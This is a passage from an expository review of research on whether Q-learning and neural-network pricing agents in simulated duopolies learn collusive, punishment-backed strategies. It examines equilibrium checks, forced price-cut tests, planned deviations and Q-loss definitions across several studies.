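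Equilibrium also had little to do with how high prices were. The average profit gain was 85.4 percent in the equilibrium sessions, which implies about 84.4 percent in the others. Calvano and colleagues take the high profits of the equilibrium sessions as evidence that supracompetitive prices do not depend on a failure to optimise. The same numbers imply that these prices do not depend on successful optimisation either. Variants of the experiment in the online appendix point the same way:

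| Change to the main experiment | Profit gain | Sessions in Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 51% |
| Random starting values in the table | 88% | 24% |
| Exploration that favours better-looking prices | 86% | 9% |
| Starting values that assume a rival at the one-shot Nash price | 73% | 65% |
| 50 prices instead of 15 | 71% | 15% |
| 100 prices instead of 15 | 70% | 68% |
| Three firms | 64% | 18% |
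| Four firms | 56% | 72% |
| Lowest price reduced to 0.99, just below cost | 61% | 87% |
| Memory of two periods | 57% | 37% |

The two variants with the highest profits have equilibrium rates of 24 and 9 percent, while the variant with the highest equilibrium rate has one of the lowest profit gains. Some of the changes in the equilibrium rate are hard to explain. Increasing the number of prices from 15 to 50 cuts the rate by more than two-thirds, but increasing it to 100 raises the rate above its level at 15, even though the agents have far more cells to learn and explore no more than before. The figure of one-half is therefore specific to one configuration rather than a general property of Q-learning.

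The answer also depends on how best responses are checked. Only one pair of agents passed in the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who solved the full decision problem and used a slightly different training schedule. They do not dispute the earlier figures, whose losses they describe as "one-step".

### Is nearly optimal good enough?

Calvano and colleagues conclude that once training is over there is very little to gain from exploiting the agents, "no matter how smart the opponent is", even when the agents are not in exact equilibrium. Often, they say, an agent misses the best response only because its ideal price falls between two prices on the grid and it has settled on the wrong one. Profit changes little near its peak, so the agent loses almost no profit by this mistake.

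The concept behind this argument is approximate equilibrium. A pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium with tolerance η if, for each agent i and every alternative strategy σ_i′,

V_i(σ_i, σ_j; s) ≥ (1 − η) × V_i(σ_i′, σ_j; s)

in the states on path. Setting η to zero gives Nash equilibrium. A pair whose on-path Q-loss, properly computed, is 0.2 percent for each agent is an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.2 percent. Two agents that charge the monopoly price whatever happens are not even close, since each forgoes 18 percent of what it could earn (6.75 instead of 8.23).

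A tolerance makes sense for a firm deciding whether to keep its software. Few managers would pay for a new pricing program to earn another 0.2 percent, and even fewer would notice they were missing it. An exact standard would also fail pairs of agents just because the researchers chose a coarse grid.

Even a small tolerance, however, can admit outcomes that are far from any exact equilibrium. In the two-price game with a known end after 100 periods, firms that both play grim trigger each earn 33.75 in total without discounting. Either firm's best deviation is to undercut in the final period, which adds 0.03, or 0.09 percent. Full collusion is therefore an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.1 percent, even though the game has no exact equilibrium with any collusion.

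The standard market has a similar problem of scale. At δ = 0.95, one period's profit is only 5 percent of the discounted total, so any single-period gain or loss looks small as a percentage. Suppose both firms charge 1.78, the most common long-run price in the main experiment. By the demand formula, a firm that undercuts once by the best amount and is not punished gains about 0.03 on a total of 6.44, or half a percent. The average loss of 0.4 percent in the sessions that failed the check is nearly as large, and the 1.8 percent loss over all states is more than three times as large. These losses are small relative to total profit but not relative to the gain from undercutting that punishment is meant to deter, so they cannot show by themselves that the agents' threats keep prices up.

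Den Boer and colleagues object for a different reason. They think a small Q-loss indicates at most that the agents are close to some equilibrium, not whether that equilibrium is collusive.

### A complete census with two prices

With only two prices and one period of memory, den Boer and colleagues could check every possible pair of strategies instead of testing one trained pair at a time. They found that training could reach only three equilibria. They then ran 1,000 simulations, with δ at 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.15, and counted where the agents ended up.

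| Final pair of strategies | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both win-stay-lose-shift | 41% |
| Both grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always D | 3.6% |
| Any other pair (no equilibrium) | about 53% |

Most simulations did not end in an equilibrium, yet both agents charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time. The two collusive equilibria can account for at most 43.4 percentage points of this. The remaining roughly 32 points, over two-fifths of the time at that price, came from pairs in which at least one agent could have earned more with a different strategy.

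Timing is part of the explanation. While a rival often prices at random, punishing and rewarding it achieves little, and always charging D is the only equilibrium. In these simulations, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium once the exploration rate falls below about 52 percent, after 6,633 periods, and win-stay-lose-shift once it falls below about 29 percent, after 12,308. By then most agents have learned to charge D. An agent that switches to C alone gets undercut and learns to switch back, so both agents usually have to try C by chance in the same period to discover that both charging C is profitable. The probability of that is about 2 percent per period when win-stay-lose-shift first becomes an equilibrium, and less than 0.01 percent by period 40,000.

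Agents reach a collusive equilibrium more often when exploration declines more slowly, up to a point. The share of simulations ending in one of the two collusive equilibria was 1 percent with the fastest decline tested, 46 percent with a decline 100 times slower, 54 percent with one 1,000 times slower, and 55 percent with one 10,000 times slower.

The 47 percent of two-price simulations that reached an equilibrium and the 50.5 percent that Calvano and colleagues report measure different things. Den Boer and colleagues require best responses in all four states, which is subgame perfection, while the 50.5 percent requires only a Nash equilibrium. A pair of one grim-trigger agent and one win-stay-lose-shift agent is a Nash equilibrium if it starts at (C,C), since neither gains by undercutting the other, but Den Boer and colleagues count it among the 53 percent that did not reach an equilibrium.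 The comparable figure for 15 prices is the share of subgame-perfect equilibria, which Calvano and colleagues describe as very rare.

### Equilibrium and collusion are separate properties

Den Boer and colleagues use the census to separate whether agents are in equilibrium from whether they collude. Two agents that always charge D, for example, are in equilibrium but do not collude. A count of equilibria therefore does not measure collusion unless the researcher also looks at what the strategies do, and the 50.5 percent figure comes without that breakdown.

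The objection is right about equilibria in general, but weaker for equilibria at high prices. Suppose a pair passes the full on-path check at a constant pair of prices that is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. At least one agent could then earn more this period by changing its price. If the rival's later prices did not respond, the change would be profitable overall, and the pair would not be an equilibrium. So the rival's strategy must include a response that makes the change unprofitable, as Harrington's definition requires. With 15 prices, the one-shot equilibria are at 1.47 and 1.51, far below the usual long-run prices. An exact Nash equilibrium at 1.78 is therefore collusive almost by definition, though its punishments may not be credible. The argument fails for approximate equilibria, because the gain from an unpunished change may fall within the tolerance. It therefore covers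 the sessions counted as Nash equilibria only if they would pass the full check.

Den Boer and colleagues acknowledge that the two-price results are limited evidence about markets with 15 prices. They claim only that nobody has shown that most of the 15-price outcomes involve collusive strategies, not that most lack them. Their census proves that the same learning rule, in a market with the same demand, can produce high prices without equilibrium on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often this happens on a larger grid. An agent with four states visits each of them constantly, so off-path learning is far easier than with 225 states. On the other hand, two prices leave no room for near misses, so the case for near-optimality has no counterpart in the two-price game. An agent that picks the wrong one of two prices is off by the full distance between competition and monopoly, whereas on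 the finer grid it may be off by four cents.

Theoretical results show more about whether trained agents can play best responses to each other than about how often they do. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) connects the fixed points of Q-learning, meaning tables that further updating would leave unchanged, to strategies with one period of memory, and gives sufficient conditions for these strategies to form a Nash equilibrium. Extra conditions are needed because a table at a fixed point can still hold wrong values for untried prices. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) proves that Q-learning agents can, with high probability, earn payoffs close to those of a subgame perfect equilibrium with limited memory in which every prescribed action is strictly better than the alternatives. But the theorem counts payoffs from the start of learning,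 so it fits agents that start near an equilibrium better than agents that find one after a long period of random pricing.

### When the states cannot be listed

The exact check requires a list of every state, and the number of states grows quickly. With m prices, n firms and k periods of memory, there are m^(nk) states. Two firms with 15 prices have 225 states if they remember one period, 50,625 if they remember two and about 577 billion if they remember five. A neural network can take in long price histories, stock levels and demand data, and can set any price in a range. A researcher could still get a good approximation for a network whose only inputs are last period's two prices by evaluating it on a fine grid, but solving the decision problem exactly is infeasible for networks with many more inputs.

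Researchers then test selected deviations instead. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained pairs of neural-network agents in the standard market with continuous prices. He used soft actor-critic, a method that trains one network to estimate how profitable each price is and another to choose prices. After training, Frick froze the networks and made one agent switch for a single period to the price that would earn it the most against its rival's last price. After 50,000 periods of training, 36 percent of these deviations lost money. The profitable ones typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

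Frick describes the pairs that withstand the test as playing mutual best responses, but the test cannot show this, because finding one deviation unprofitable leaves every other price, and every longer plan, untested. The remaining 64 percent of cases are conclusive, since a single profitable deviation proves that an agent is not playing a best response, at least at the discount factor of 0.95 that Frick used for the evaluation. This standard is somewhat harsh, because the agents had learned to maximise average profit without discounting.

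## What does a forced price cut show?

Checking for best responses shows whether two strategies form an equilibrium, but not what the agents would do if one of them cut its price. To find that out, a researcher makes one trained agent undercut its rival for a single period and records how both agents price afterwards. This forced-deviation test doesn't require a list of states, so it also works for neural networks. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit the test with making the study by Calvano and colleagues a landmark for competition policy.

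### The test in the standard market

Calvano and colleagues ran the test on all 1,000 sessions of their main experiment, in four steps:

1. Freeze both strategies and start from the prices the agents have settled on.
2. In period 1, override one agent and make it charge a lower price. The rival sets its price at the same moment, so it still charges its long-run price.
3. From period 2 on, let both agents follow their learned strategies and record the prices.
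4. Compare the deviating agent's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

In the main version, the forced price is the one that maximizes the agent's profit in period 1. For sessions that ended in a price cycle, Calvano and colleagues started a deviation from each point of the cycle and averaged the results.

On average, the rival cut its own price in period 2, and both agents then raised their prices step by step. The price war usually ended after five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the agent that made the first cut lost money by doing so.

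Calvano and colleagues then repeated the test with every lower price on the grid. The results for sessions in which both agents had settled on 1.78, the most common long-run price, look like this:

| Forced price in period 1 | Rival's price in period 2 | Deviating agent's price in period 2 | Average loss from the cut | Cuts that lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 4% | 99% |
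| 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 3% | 98% |
| 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 3% | 96% |
| 1.66 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 3% | 98% |
| 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 3% | 98% |

Whatever the size of the cut, both agents charged about 1.55 in period 2, far below 1.78 but above the one-shot Nash price of 1.473. The period 2 prices are approximate because they come from average percentage changes. An agent that had cut its price to 1.43 raised it, and one that had cut to 1.74 lowered it further. Calvano and colleagues infer that the deviating agent anticipates the price war. Its rival was still charging 1.78 in period 1, so it would otherwise have no reason to cut its price further.

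The loss of 3 to 4 percent of discounted profit comes to between 0.19 and 0.26. The cut itself adds at most about 0.03, so the price war costs the agent at least seven times what it gained by undercutting.

None of the sessions showed grim trigger, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to its fragility while agents are still exploring. The observed behavior looks more like Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy, except that the punishment is mild and the return to long-run prices is gradual. In 92 percent of sessions, the frozen strategies led back to the long-run prices from every one of the 225 states, so the agents also recover when both deviate at once.

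### Could the averages mislead?

Den Boer and colleagues are not persuaded by the price paths, because the paths are averages over many sessions. An average can show a cut, a price war and a recovery even if a substantial share of the sessions followed another path, such as an erratic zigzag. They would like a formal definition of a reward-punishment scheme and a count of the sessions that meet that definition.

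The 2020 paper gives no such count, but it does report the share of cuts that lost money, which is hard to explain unless the rival responded. If the rival had kept charging 1.78, the demand formula implies that the deviating agent would have earned at least its old profit at any price from 1.47 to 1.78. It could have lost money only by cutting below 1.47 or by later raising its price above 1.78, and on average it did neither. In most sessions, then, the rival's lower price must have caused the loss. The objection still applies to the finer description, because the share of losing cuts does not show how many sessions had a clean price war followed by a gradual recovery. Calvano and colleagues write that the intensity of the punishment varies "rather capriciously" with the distance from the long-run prices.

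In a simple enough market, researchers can read the agents' strategies directly instead of inferring them from price paths. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) does this for Q-learning agents in a stylised market. The agents learn to punish price cuts, and the most successful ones learn win-stay-lose-shift.

### Overshooting

Calvano and colleagues use the last row of the table as evidence that the agents are punishing a price cut, rather than merely drifting back to a resting point as many stable systems do after a disturbance. After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, a system that was drifting back would be expected to climb from 1.74, but the agents first dropped to about 1.55. They call this overshooting and argue that it would be difficult to explain as a mechanical return but makes perfect sense as part of a punishment.

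Overshooting is evidence against a smooth return, but it may have a less purposeful explanation than punishment. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that against a rival that always prices at random, the best price is 1.58 in every state. Early in training, each agent faces a rival that prices almost at random, and this is also when the agents visit off-path states most often. If their table entries for those states were still highest for prices near 1.58, any departure from the long-run prices, large or small, would send both agents to roughly the same low price. The prices of 1.55 to 1.58 in the table fit this explanation about as well as they fit a learned punishment. Neither paper tests it, and it would not by itself explain why the agents then raise their prices again.

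An agent considering a price cut has no reason to care where its rival's response came from, because the cut loses money either way. The origin matters more for whether the punishment is credible. A response left over from early training may no longer be the punisher's best price once its rival has stopped experimenting, and the punisher would then do better to change it.

### A price war without an equilibrium

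Even a perfectly clean price war in a single session does not prove that the strategies are an equilibrium. Den Boer and colleagues show this with a pair of strategies from the two-price game, where C is the monopoly price and D the one-shot Nash price. They write a strategy as four letters, giving the agent's price after (C,C), (C,D), (D,C) and (D,D), with its own last price first. Firm 1 uses CCDC and firm 2 uses CDCC. Both charge C until the researcher forces firm 1 to undercut:

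| Period | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 0.3375 |
| 1 | D (forced) | C | 0.3679 |
| 2 | D | D | 0.2229 |
| 3 | C | C | 0.3375 |

Firm 2 responds to firm 1's forced price cut with a cut of its own. Firm 1 keeps its price low for a period, as if accepting punishment, and then both firms return to the monopoly price. The deviation loses firm 1 money at any discount factor above 0.265. This threshold is the same as for win-stay-lose-shift because the price war is the same for firm 1. By the standards of the forced-deviation test, this is a clear reward-punishment scheme.

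But if firm 2 makes the cut, the state becomes (C,D), where firm 1's strategy is to charge C. Firm 2 gains 0.03 and is not punished. Because firm 1 charges C after every undercut, firm 2 could charge D forever. At δ = 0.95, it would earn a discounted total of 7.36, 9 percent more than the 6.75 it would earn by staying at C, and firm 1 would be left with about a third of its collusive profit.

Firm 1's strategy, CCDC, is a best response to firm 2's strategy from all four states at δ = 0.95. Firm 2's strategy is not a best response to firm 1's, because it fails to exploit a rival that never retaliates. Forcing firm 1 to deviate tests whether firm 2 punishes, and it does. To discover that firm 1 does not punish, a researcher must also force firm 2 to deviate.

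The obvious fix is to test both agents, which would expose this pair. The published figures for the 15-price market also limit how common pairs with only one retaliating agent can be. The two agents learn in the same way, so each is equally likely to be the one that can undercut without retaliation. Forcing one arbitrarily chosen agent to cut its price should therefore be profitable in about half of the sessions with such a pair. The forced cut was profitable in fewer than a twentieth of all sessions, so at most about a tenth can contain one. The counterexample proves that a price war can occur without an equilibrium, but not that one side's failure to retaliate is usually the reason when the inference is wrong.

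### Price rises start price wars too

Den Boer and colleagues also ask for tests of other departures, including permanent price cuts and permanent price rises. In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, Epivent and Lambin (2024) found that a price rise also sets off an aggressive price war.

This is odd if the purpose of the price war is to protect high prices. Suppose both firms charge 1.78 and one raises its price to 1.93. By the demand formula, its profit for the period falls from 0.32 to 0.26, while its rival's rises from 0.32 to 0.40. The rival has no need to deter such a move, and a human manager who had just gained customers this way would be unlikely to respond with a price war.

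An equilibrium strategy may still respond to a price rise as it does to a cut. Consider two firms that charge 1.78 as long as both did so last period, and 1.47 otherwise. This is grim trigger on the 15-price grid, and at δ = 0.95 it is subgame perfect. If one firm raises its price to 1.93, both charge 1.47 from the next period on, just as they would after a cut. Neither can gain by charging a different price, because 1.47 is the best reply to 1.47. The theory requires only that each agent's response to a departure be optimal for that agent, whether or not the departure was harmful. Epivent and Lambin accept this and describe the behaviour as "admissible in equilibrium".

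Frick goes further and argues that a collusive strategy should punish a price rise, even one that benefits the other agent, because the rise disrupts the equilibrium. But equilibrium allows this punishment without requiring it. A strategy that ignored price rises could support the same high prices, since a firm already loses profit by raising its price.

Epivent and Lambin's finding weakens the evidence that the agents have learned to punish undercutting in particular, since price wars also follow a move that needs no deterrent. The leftover-entry account of overshooting predicts this pattern, because on that account any unfamiliar pair of prices leads to low prices. We would also expect it from Calvano and colleagues' finding that their agents respond in much the same way whether one firm departs or both do.

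Epivent and Lambin also found that agents can settle on outcomes less profitable than the one-shot Nash equilibrium and punish deviations from them. Repeated-game theory also allows this, because firms can hold each other to low profits by threatening even lower ones, as in the first phase of Abreu's stick-and-carrot scheme. Such an outcome is not collusion. A price war after a forced deviation is therefore compatible with high prices, competitive prices, and prices that leave firms worse off than competition would.

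### The same test in other markets

In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) trained Q-learning agents that take turns setting prices, like the firms in Maskin and Tirole's model. The agents can converge to collusive equilibria when they have few prices to choose from, but as the number of prices grows, they increasingly end in asymmetric cycles that stay above the competitive level. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* lists Klein's agents among those that learn to punish price cuts.

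A forced price cut is harder to interpret in this market than in the standard one, because an agent that has been undercut can immediately win back customers by cutting its own price, whether or not that deters future cuts. It is even harder to interpret when prices cycle, because undercutting is then part of normal play and a forced cut may only move the agents to a later point in the same cycle.

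The temptation to undercut also changes with demand. Collusion theory predicts that it is stronger in a boom, when a price cut brings a larger immediate gain, so colluding firms may have to charge less in booms than in slumps. The Q-learning agents in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), which can observe the shocks, learn this countercyclical pattern only if they remember past prices. When demand fluctuates this way, a test that forces a price cut only when demand is low would understate the temptation.

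#### Neural networks

Frick's neural-network agents did much worse on the test than the Q-learning agents. Before each forced cut, Frick let the frozen networks play for 50 periods so that their prices could settle. He also ran the test at several points during training:

| Periods of training | Cuts that did not pay | Median gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 0.0012% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 0.0042% |
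| 30,000 | 29% | 0.0071% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 0.0059% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 0.0029% |

Frick interprets the increase from 29 to 36 percent as a sign that the agents learned to punish price cuts. The evidence for an increase is weak because the 95 percent confidence intervals, 23 to 36 percent and 30 to 43 percent, overlap. The share of unprofitable cuts is highest at the start of the table, when prices were still close to the one-shot Nash price. Near that price, an agent has almost nothing to gain by changing its price, so a cut can be unprofitable even without punishment, and a high share of unprofitable cuts is evidence of deterrence only if prices are high.

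The tiny gains in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because Frick averages the percentage change in the agent's profit over 100 periods. An agent that earns 1 percent more in one period and the same in the other 99 has a gain of 0.01 percent. Average profit in these simulations was about 30 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, which corresponds to both firms charging about 1.56. By the demand formula, the best cut from that price raises profit by about 1 percent in the period it is made. A gain of 0.01 percent is therefore roughly what an agent would get by undercutting a typical rival that did not respond.

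When the cut was unprofitable, the price war was short. The rival punished the cut for one period, and then the agents matched each other at gradually higher prices until they returned to their original prices. Frick shows that this happened in every session that passed the test, which answers the concern about averages for those sessions. But his price paths cover only those sessions. About a fifth of the simulations in which the cut was profitable also had a price war, but it was too weak to deter the cut.

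In one session that Frick examined in detail, the outcome depended on the size of the forced price cut. Prices returned to the high level after a small cut, but settled at a second resting point near the one-shot Nash price after a large one. A researcher who tried only small or only large cuts on this pair of agents would have wrongly concluded that prices always recover or never recover, respectively.

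Frick also forced the price cut for five periods in a row. Of the deviations that were unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83 percent were still unprofitable when they lasted five, while about one in six became profitable. Calvano and colleagues also tried five-period deviations and report that prices followed a similar pattern to the one after a single-period cut.

The test is most useful for detecting agents that do not punish at all. Frick mentions another learning method, proximal policy optimisation, whose agents reached profit gains above 80 percent within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally. Judged by profit alone, they would look like far better colluders than the agents in the table.

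#### Selling seasons with an end

Airline seats and hotel rooms lose their value on a known date. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) simulates two firms that sell a limited stock over a season of 20 periods, before a new season begins with fresh stock. The agents see the last prices, the remaining stocks and the date, but carry no memory of one season into the next. The limited stock raises the competitive price to 1.693, because a firm that may sell out has less to gain from undercutting. The monopoly price remains 1.925.

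Friedrich and colleagues note that collusion should unravel here from the last period backwards, so competing throughout the season is the only Nash equilibrium. The trained agents still charged more than the competitive price. On an index where 0 is competition and 1 is full collusion, deep Q-networks (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) scored 0.23, and agents using proximal policy optimisation scored 0.43.

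When Friedrich and colleagues forced one of the deep Q-networks to cut its price in period 1 or period 9, the rival reacted only slightly and both agents soon returned to their usual prices. The deviating agent broke even over the season because the punishment only just cancelled its gain, and the rival lost 0.2 percent. Friedrich and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the agents maintain collusion through rewards and punishments. They base this partly on the learned strategies, in which an agent always responds to a rival's cut by pricing below the previous level.

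If theory rules out a collusive equilibrium, some deviation must be profitable, and the agents' own behaviour suggests that it comes late in the season. Both deep Q-networks cut their prices unprompted near the end. They had apparently learned that late cuts go unpunished, but not that an agent whose rival is about to start competing anyway has little to lose by starting one period earlier. Friedrich and colleagues found more collusion in longer seasons, and suggest that agents exploring largely at random are unlikely to discover this whole chain of reasoning. Neither of the study's forced cuts fell in the last periods, so the test did not cover the part of the season in which the strategies were easiest to exploit.

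### What one forced cut can establish

In the notation for discounted profits, a forced cut by agent i to price p checks a single inequality:

π_i(p, σ_j(s*)) + δ V_i(σ_i, σ_j; s′) ≤ V_i(σ_i, σ_j; s*)

Here s* is the state where the agents have settled, and s′ is the pair of prices after the cut. The left-hand side is the deviating agent's profit from cutting once and then returning to its learned strategy σ_i, and the right-hand side is its profit from never cutting. If the inequality fails, the strategies are not an equilibrium. If it holds, it shows only that one agent cannot gain from one deviation in one state. Subgame perfection in the standard market requires 6,300 such inequalities. Trying every other price for each agent at s* covers 28 of them.

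The forced-deviation test can miss many sessions that are not in equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues found that 49.5 percent of their sessions did not end in a Nash equilibrium, yet fewer than 5 percent of the forced price cuts were profitable. At least nine in ten of the non-equilibrium sessions must therefore have passed the test.

The inequality also includes only the deviating agent's profit. A punishment is credible if punishing is the rival's best choice, which depends on the rival's profit in state s′. The test as usually reported leaves out that profit.

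Finally, the loss from a cut depends on the strategy the deviating agent returns to afterward. In the main experiment, agents lost 1.8 percent on average over all states by not pricing as well as they could, about half of the 3 to 4 percent they lost from a forced cut. Some of the measured punishment may therefore come from the deviating agent's own mispricing in a state it rarely visited during training. An agent that planned its prices for the periods after the cut would lose less, and might gain.

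## Can a planned deviation pay where a single price cut does not?

In a forced-deviation test, the agent that cuts its price goes straight back to its learned strategy. An agent looking for the most profitable deviation could instead cut its price, choose its own prices during the price war that follows, and never return to its old prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated what the best plan of this kind would earn in the standard market and compared that with what the same agents would earn from a single cut.

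They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents for two million periods each, then switched off learning and exploration. A forced price cut had much the same effect as in the original experiment. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and both prices later returned to their old pattern in 1,006. On average, the deviating agent gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards, a net loss of 0.173. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

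Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then held each agent's rival to its learned strategy and solved exactly for the agent's most profitable plan across all 225 states. The best plan earned 17.5 percent more than the learned strategy on average, with a median gain of 16.2 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair. On a typical discounted profit of 6.4, the best plan adds about 1.1, while a single price cut loses 0.17.

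### What a profitable plan could look like

These gains are too large to come only from undercutting a rival that fails to react. Suppose both firms charge 1.775, the average price in these pairs, and one never changes its price. Under the demand formula, the other firm's best price is about 1.60 in every period, which earns it 9.7 percent more than before. But half the agents could gain at least 16.2 percent.

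One possible reason is that some agents had ended up with lower profits than their rivals. An agent charging 1.85 against a rival at 1.70 could earn 27 percent more by changing its price if the rival kept its own. Another possible reason is that a planned deviation can lead the rival to charge more than it usually does. The largest gain in the study was 93.7 percent. No agent can earn more than about 0.43 per period on this grid, so the agent with that gain had been earning at most 0.22, slightly less than in one-shot competition.

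An invented case shows how steering could work. Both agents charge 1.78 and earn 0.322 per period, for a discounted total of 6.44. An agent that cuts its price earns 0.353 once and then 0.25 in each of five periods of price war. If it follows its learned strategy after the cut, prices then return to 1.78 and its total is 6.16, which is 0.28 less than if it had not cut. But suppose the rival's table still has an odd entry from early training that makes it charge 1.93 after any period in which it charged 1.93 and the agent charged 1.66. If some sequence of prices during the price war leads to that state, the agent can charge 1.66 from then on and earn 0.414 per period. Its total is then 7.51, or 17 percent more than from staying at 1.78.

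Learning algorithms can also find exploitative strategies without solving the problem exactly. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud found that when one of two colluding algorithms is retrained alone, it learns to exploit the other.

### How one-step losses add up

Calvano and colleagues classified about half of their sessions as Nash equilibria and reported an average on-path loss of 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think both sets of results can be right, because they interpret the 0.2 percent as the loss from a single step. Whether this interpretation works depends on what the agent is assumed to do after that step.

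For a fixed rival strategy, V(s) is the discounted profit an agent earns from state s with its learned strategy, and V*(s) is the most it could earn from s with any strategy.

Suppose first that the agent charges some price p once and then follows its learned strategy, as in a forced-deviation test. Its gain is

A(s, p) = π(p, σ_j(s)) + δV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. Now take a longer plan that charges p_0, p_1, p_2 and so on, and passes through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on. If we discount these one-step gains and add them up, the δV(s′) in each period cancels the −V(s) in the next. What remains is

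A(s_0, p_0) + δA(s_1, p_1) + δ²A(s_2, p_2) + … = (total profit from the plan) − V(s_0)

A plan's gain is therefore the sum of the one-step gains in the states it visits, most of which the agents may never reach in normal play. If no price has a positive A in the agents' usual state, the plan's first step cannot be profitable by itself, but later steps can still make the whole plan profitable. In the invented case, the first step loses 0.28 and the later ones add 1.35. At δ = 0.95, a plan can earn 17.5 percent more than the learned strategy if its one-step gains average 0.9 percent of the agent's discounted profit.

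The result is different if the agent is assumed to play as well as possible after the step. This is the usual meaning of an optimal Q-value: as a planning textbook explains in section *10.4.3 Q-Learning*, it values one arbitrary choice followed by the optimal plan. The loss from charging the learned price σ_i(s) is then

L(s) = V*(s) − [π(σ_i(s), σ_j(s)) + δV*(s′)]

The learned strategy's own profit satisfies V(s) = π(σ_i(s), σ_j(s)) + δV(s′). Combining the two equations gives

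V*(s) − V(s) = L(s) + δ[V*(s′) − V(s′)]

and repeating the step in every later period gives

V*(s_0) − V(s_0) = L(s_0) + δL(s_1) + δ²L(s_2) + …

This time the states are those the agents visit in normal play. If L is zero in all of them, no plan of any length can beat the learned strategy. But an agent that loses a little at its usual prices loses it again every period, so a steady loss of 0.2 percent adds up to 0.2 × 20 = 4 percent of the best possible profit.

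### Which loss did Calvano and colleagues measure?

A loss can also compare two whole strategies, V* with V, without singling out a step. The published figures mean something different in each case:

| What the loss compares | Zero loss on path means | An on-path loss of 0.2 percent means |
|---|---|---|
| One price change, then the learned strategy | No single price change pays | No limit on what a longer plan gains |
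| One learned price, then the best possible play | Best response | A longer plan gains about 4 percent |
| The whole learned strategy with a best response | Best response | A longer plan gains about 0.2 percent |

The wording mostly supports the last row, which matches how Calvano and colleagues define the Q-loss in their online appendix. The main paper is less clear, because the linear equations it describes fit only the first row.

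An earlier draft, from January 2019, also points to the last row. In it, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues compared each agent's learned table with the theoretical one. Once a pair of agents has settled, the learned value of an agent's usual price equals the discounted profit it is earning, so on path this comparison should measure the whole gain from a best response. In that draft's version of the market, agents that were not playing best responses could gain about 1 percent on average. A test of single price changes is not enough to establish the conclusion in their December 2019 draft that trained algorithms "cannot be exploited", or the published paper's softer conclusion that there is "very little scope" for exploitation.

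The numbers are hard to reconcile with the last row. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs without the periodic restarts used in the main population, and stopped only when the strategies had stabilised, as Calvano and colleagues did. A single price cut lost money in all five pairs, but the best planned deviation gained 10.4 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues report an average on-path loss of 0.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percent. If those figures measured the whole gain from deviating, five similar pairs would almost never average 10 percent.

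The middle row fits the five pairs better. It implies an average total loss of about 4 percent and a standard deviation of about 8 percent, so five pairs could average 10 percent by chance. But it also implies that half of the original sessions were true Nash equilibria, compared with one pair in 1,024 in the replication. Differences in training would have to account for almost all of that gap.

Under the reading in the first row, there is no conflict. The on-path loss then does not measure what longer plans could gain, and the average loss over all states, 1.8 percent, is twice what a plan needs per step to gain 17.5 percent. The published results on price cuts are also compatible with this reading, but only narrowly. For each of the nine possible cuts from 1.78, between 1 and 4 percent were profitable, and these shares add up to 21 percent. With two agents, profitable cuts could therefore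 explain failures in at most 42 percent of such sessions. Of the sessions where both agents settled on one common price, 31 percent failed the equilibrium check. For cuts to explain all of these failures, different cuts would have to be profitable in mostly different sessions. Some failures could instead come from profitable price rises.

The definitions suggest a comparison of whole strategies, while the results look more like a test of single steps. Calvano and colleagues published their programs in *Data and Code for "Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing and collusion"* (2020), so checking the routine that calculates the loss can show which they used. On any of the three definitions, the share of Nash equilibria in the main experiment is at most 50.5 percent.

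Training also matters. Training until strategies stabilised reduced the average gain from 17.5 to 10.4 percent, although five pairs are too few to measure the change precisely. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report only the average for these pairs, so we cannot tell whether any of them was an exact equilibrium.

### Did the agents learn to punish at all?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso go further and argue that the agents have no punishment scheme. They support this with several other tests, which they call audits, of the same frozen strategies. We can check each audit by asking whether two agents known to be in equilibrium would pass it.

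The audit they consider pivotal concerns the return to high prices. Frozen strategies always end in constant prices or a cycle, because there are only 225 states. In 89 percent of trained pairs, play reached the same end point from every one of them. Prices in such a pair will recover from any disturbance, whatever caused it. For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers:

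| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of separate end points | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Forced deviations followed by a return to the old prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average time to return | 5.1 periods | 14.1 periods |

Even random tables usually lead back to the old prices, so a recovery after a price cut is weak evidence that agents have learned to forgive a punished rival. It isn't evidence against punishment either, because two agents playing win-stay-lose-shift also return to the monopoly price from every state, and their strategies are subgame perfect at δ = 0.95. A rival's response deters a cut if the agent that deviates loses money by doing so, and in most of the trained pairs a single cut does lose money.

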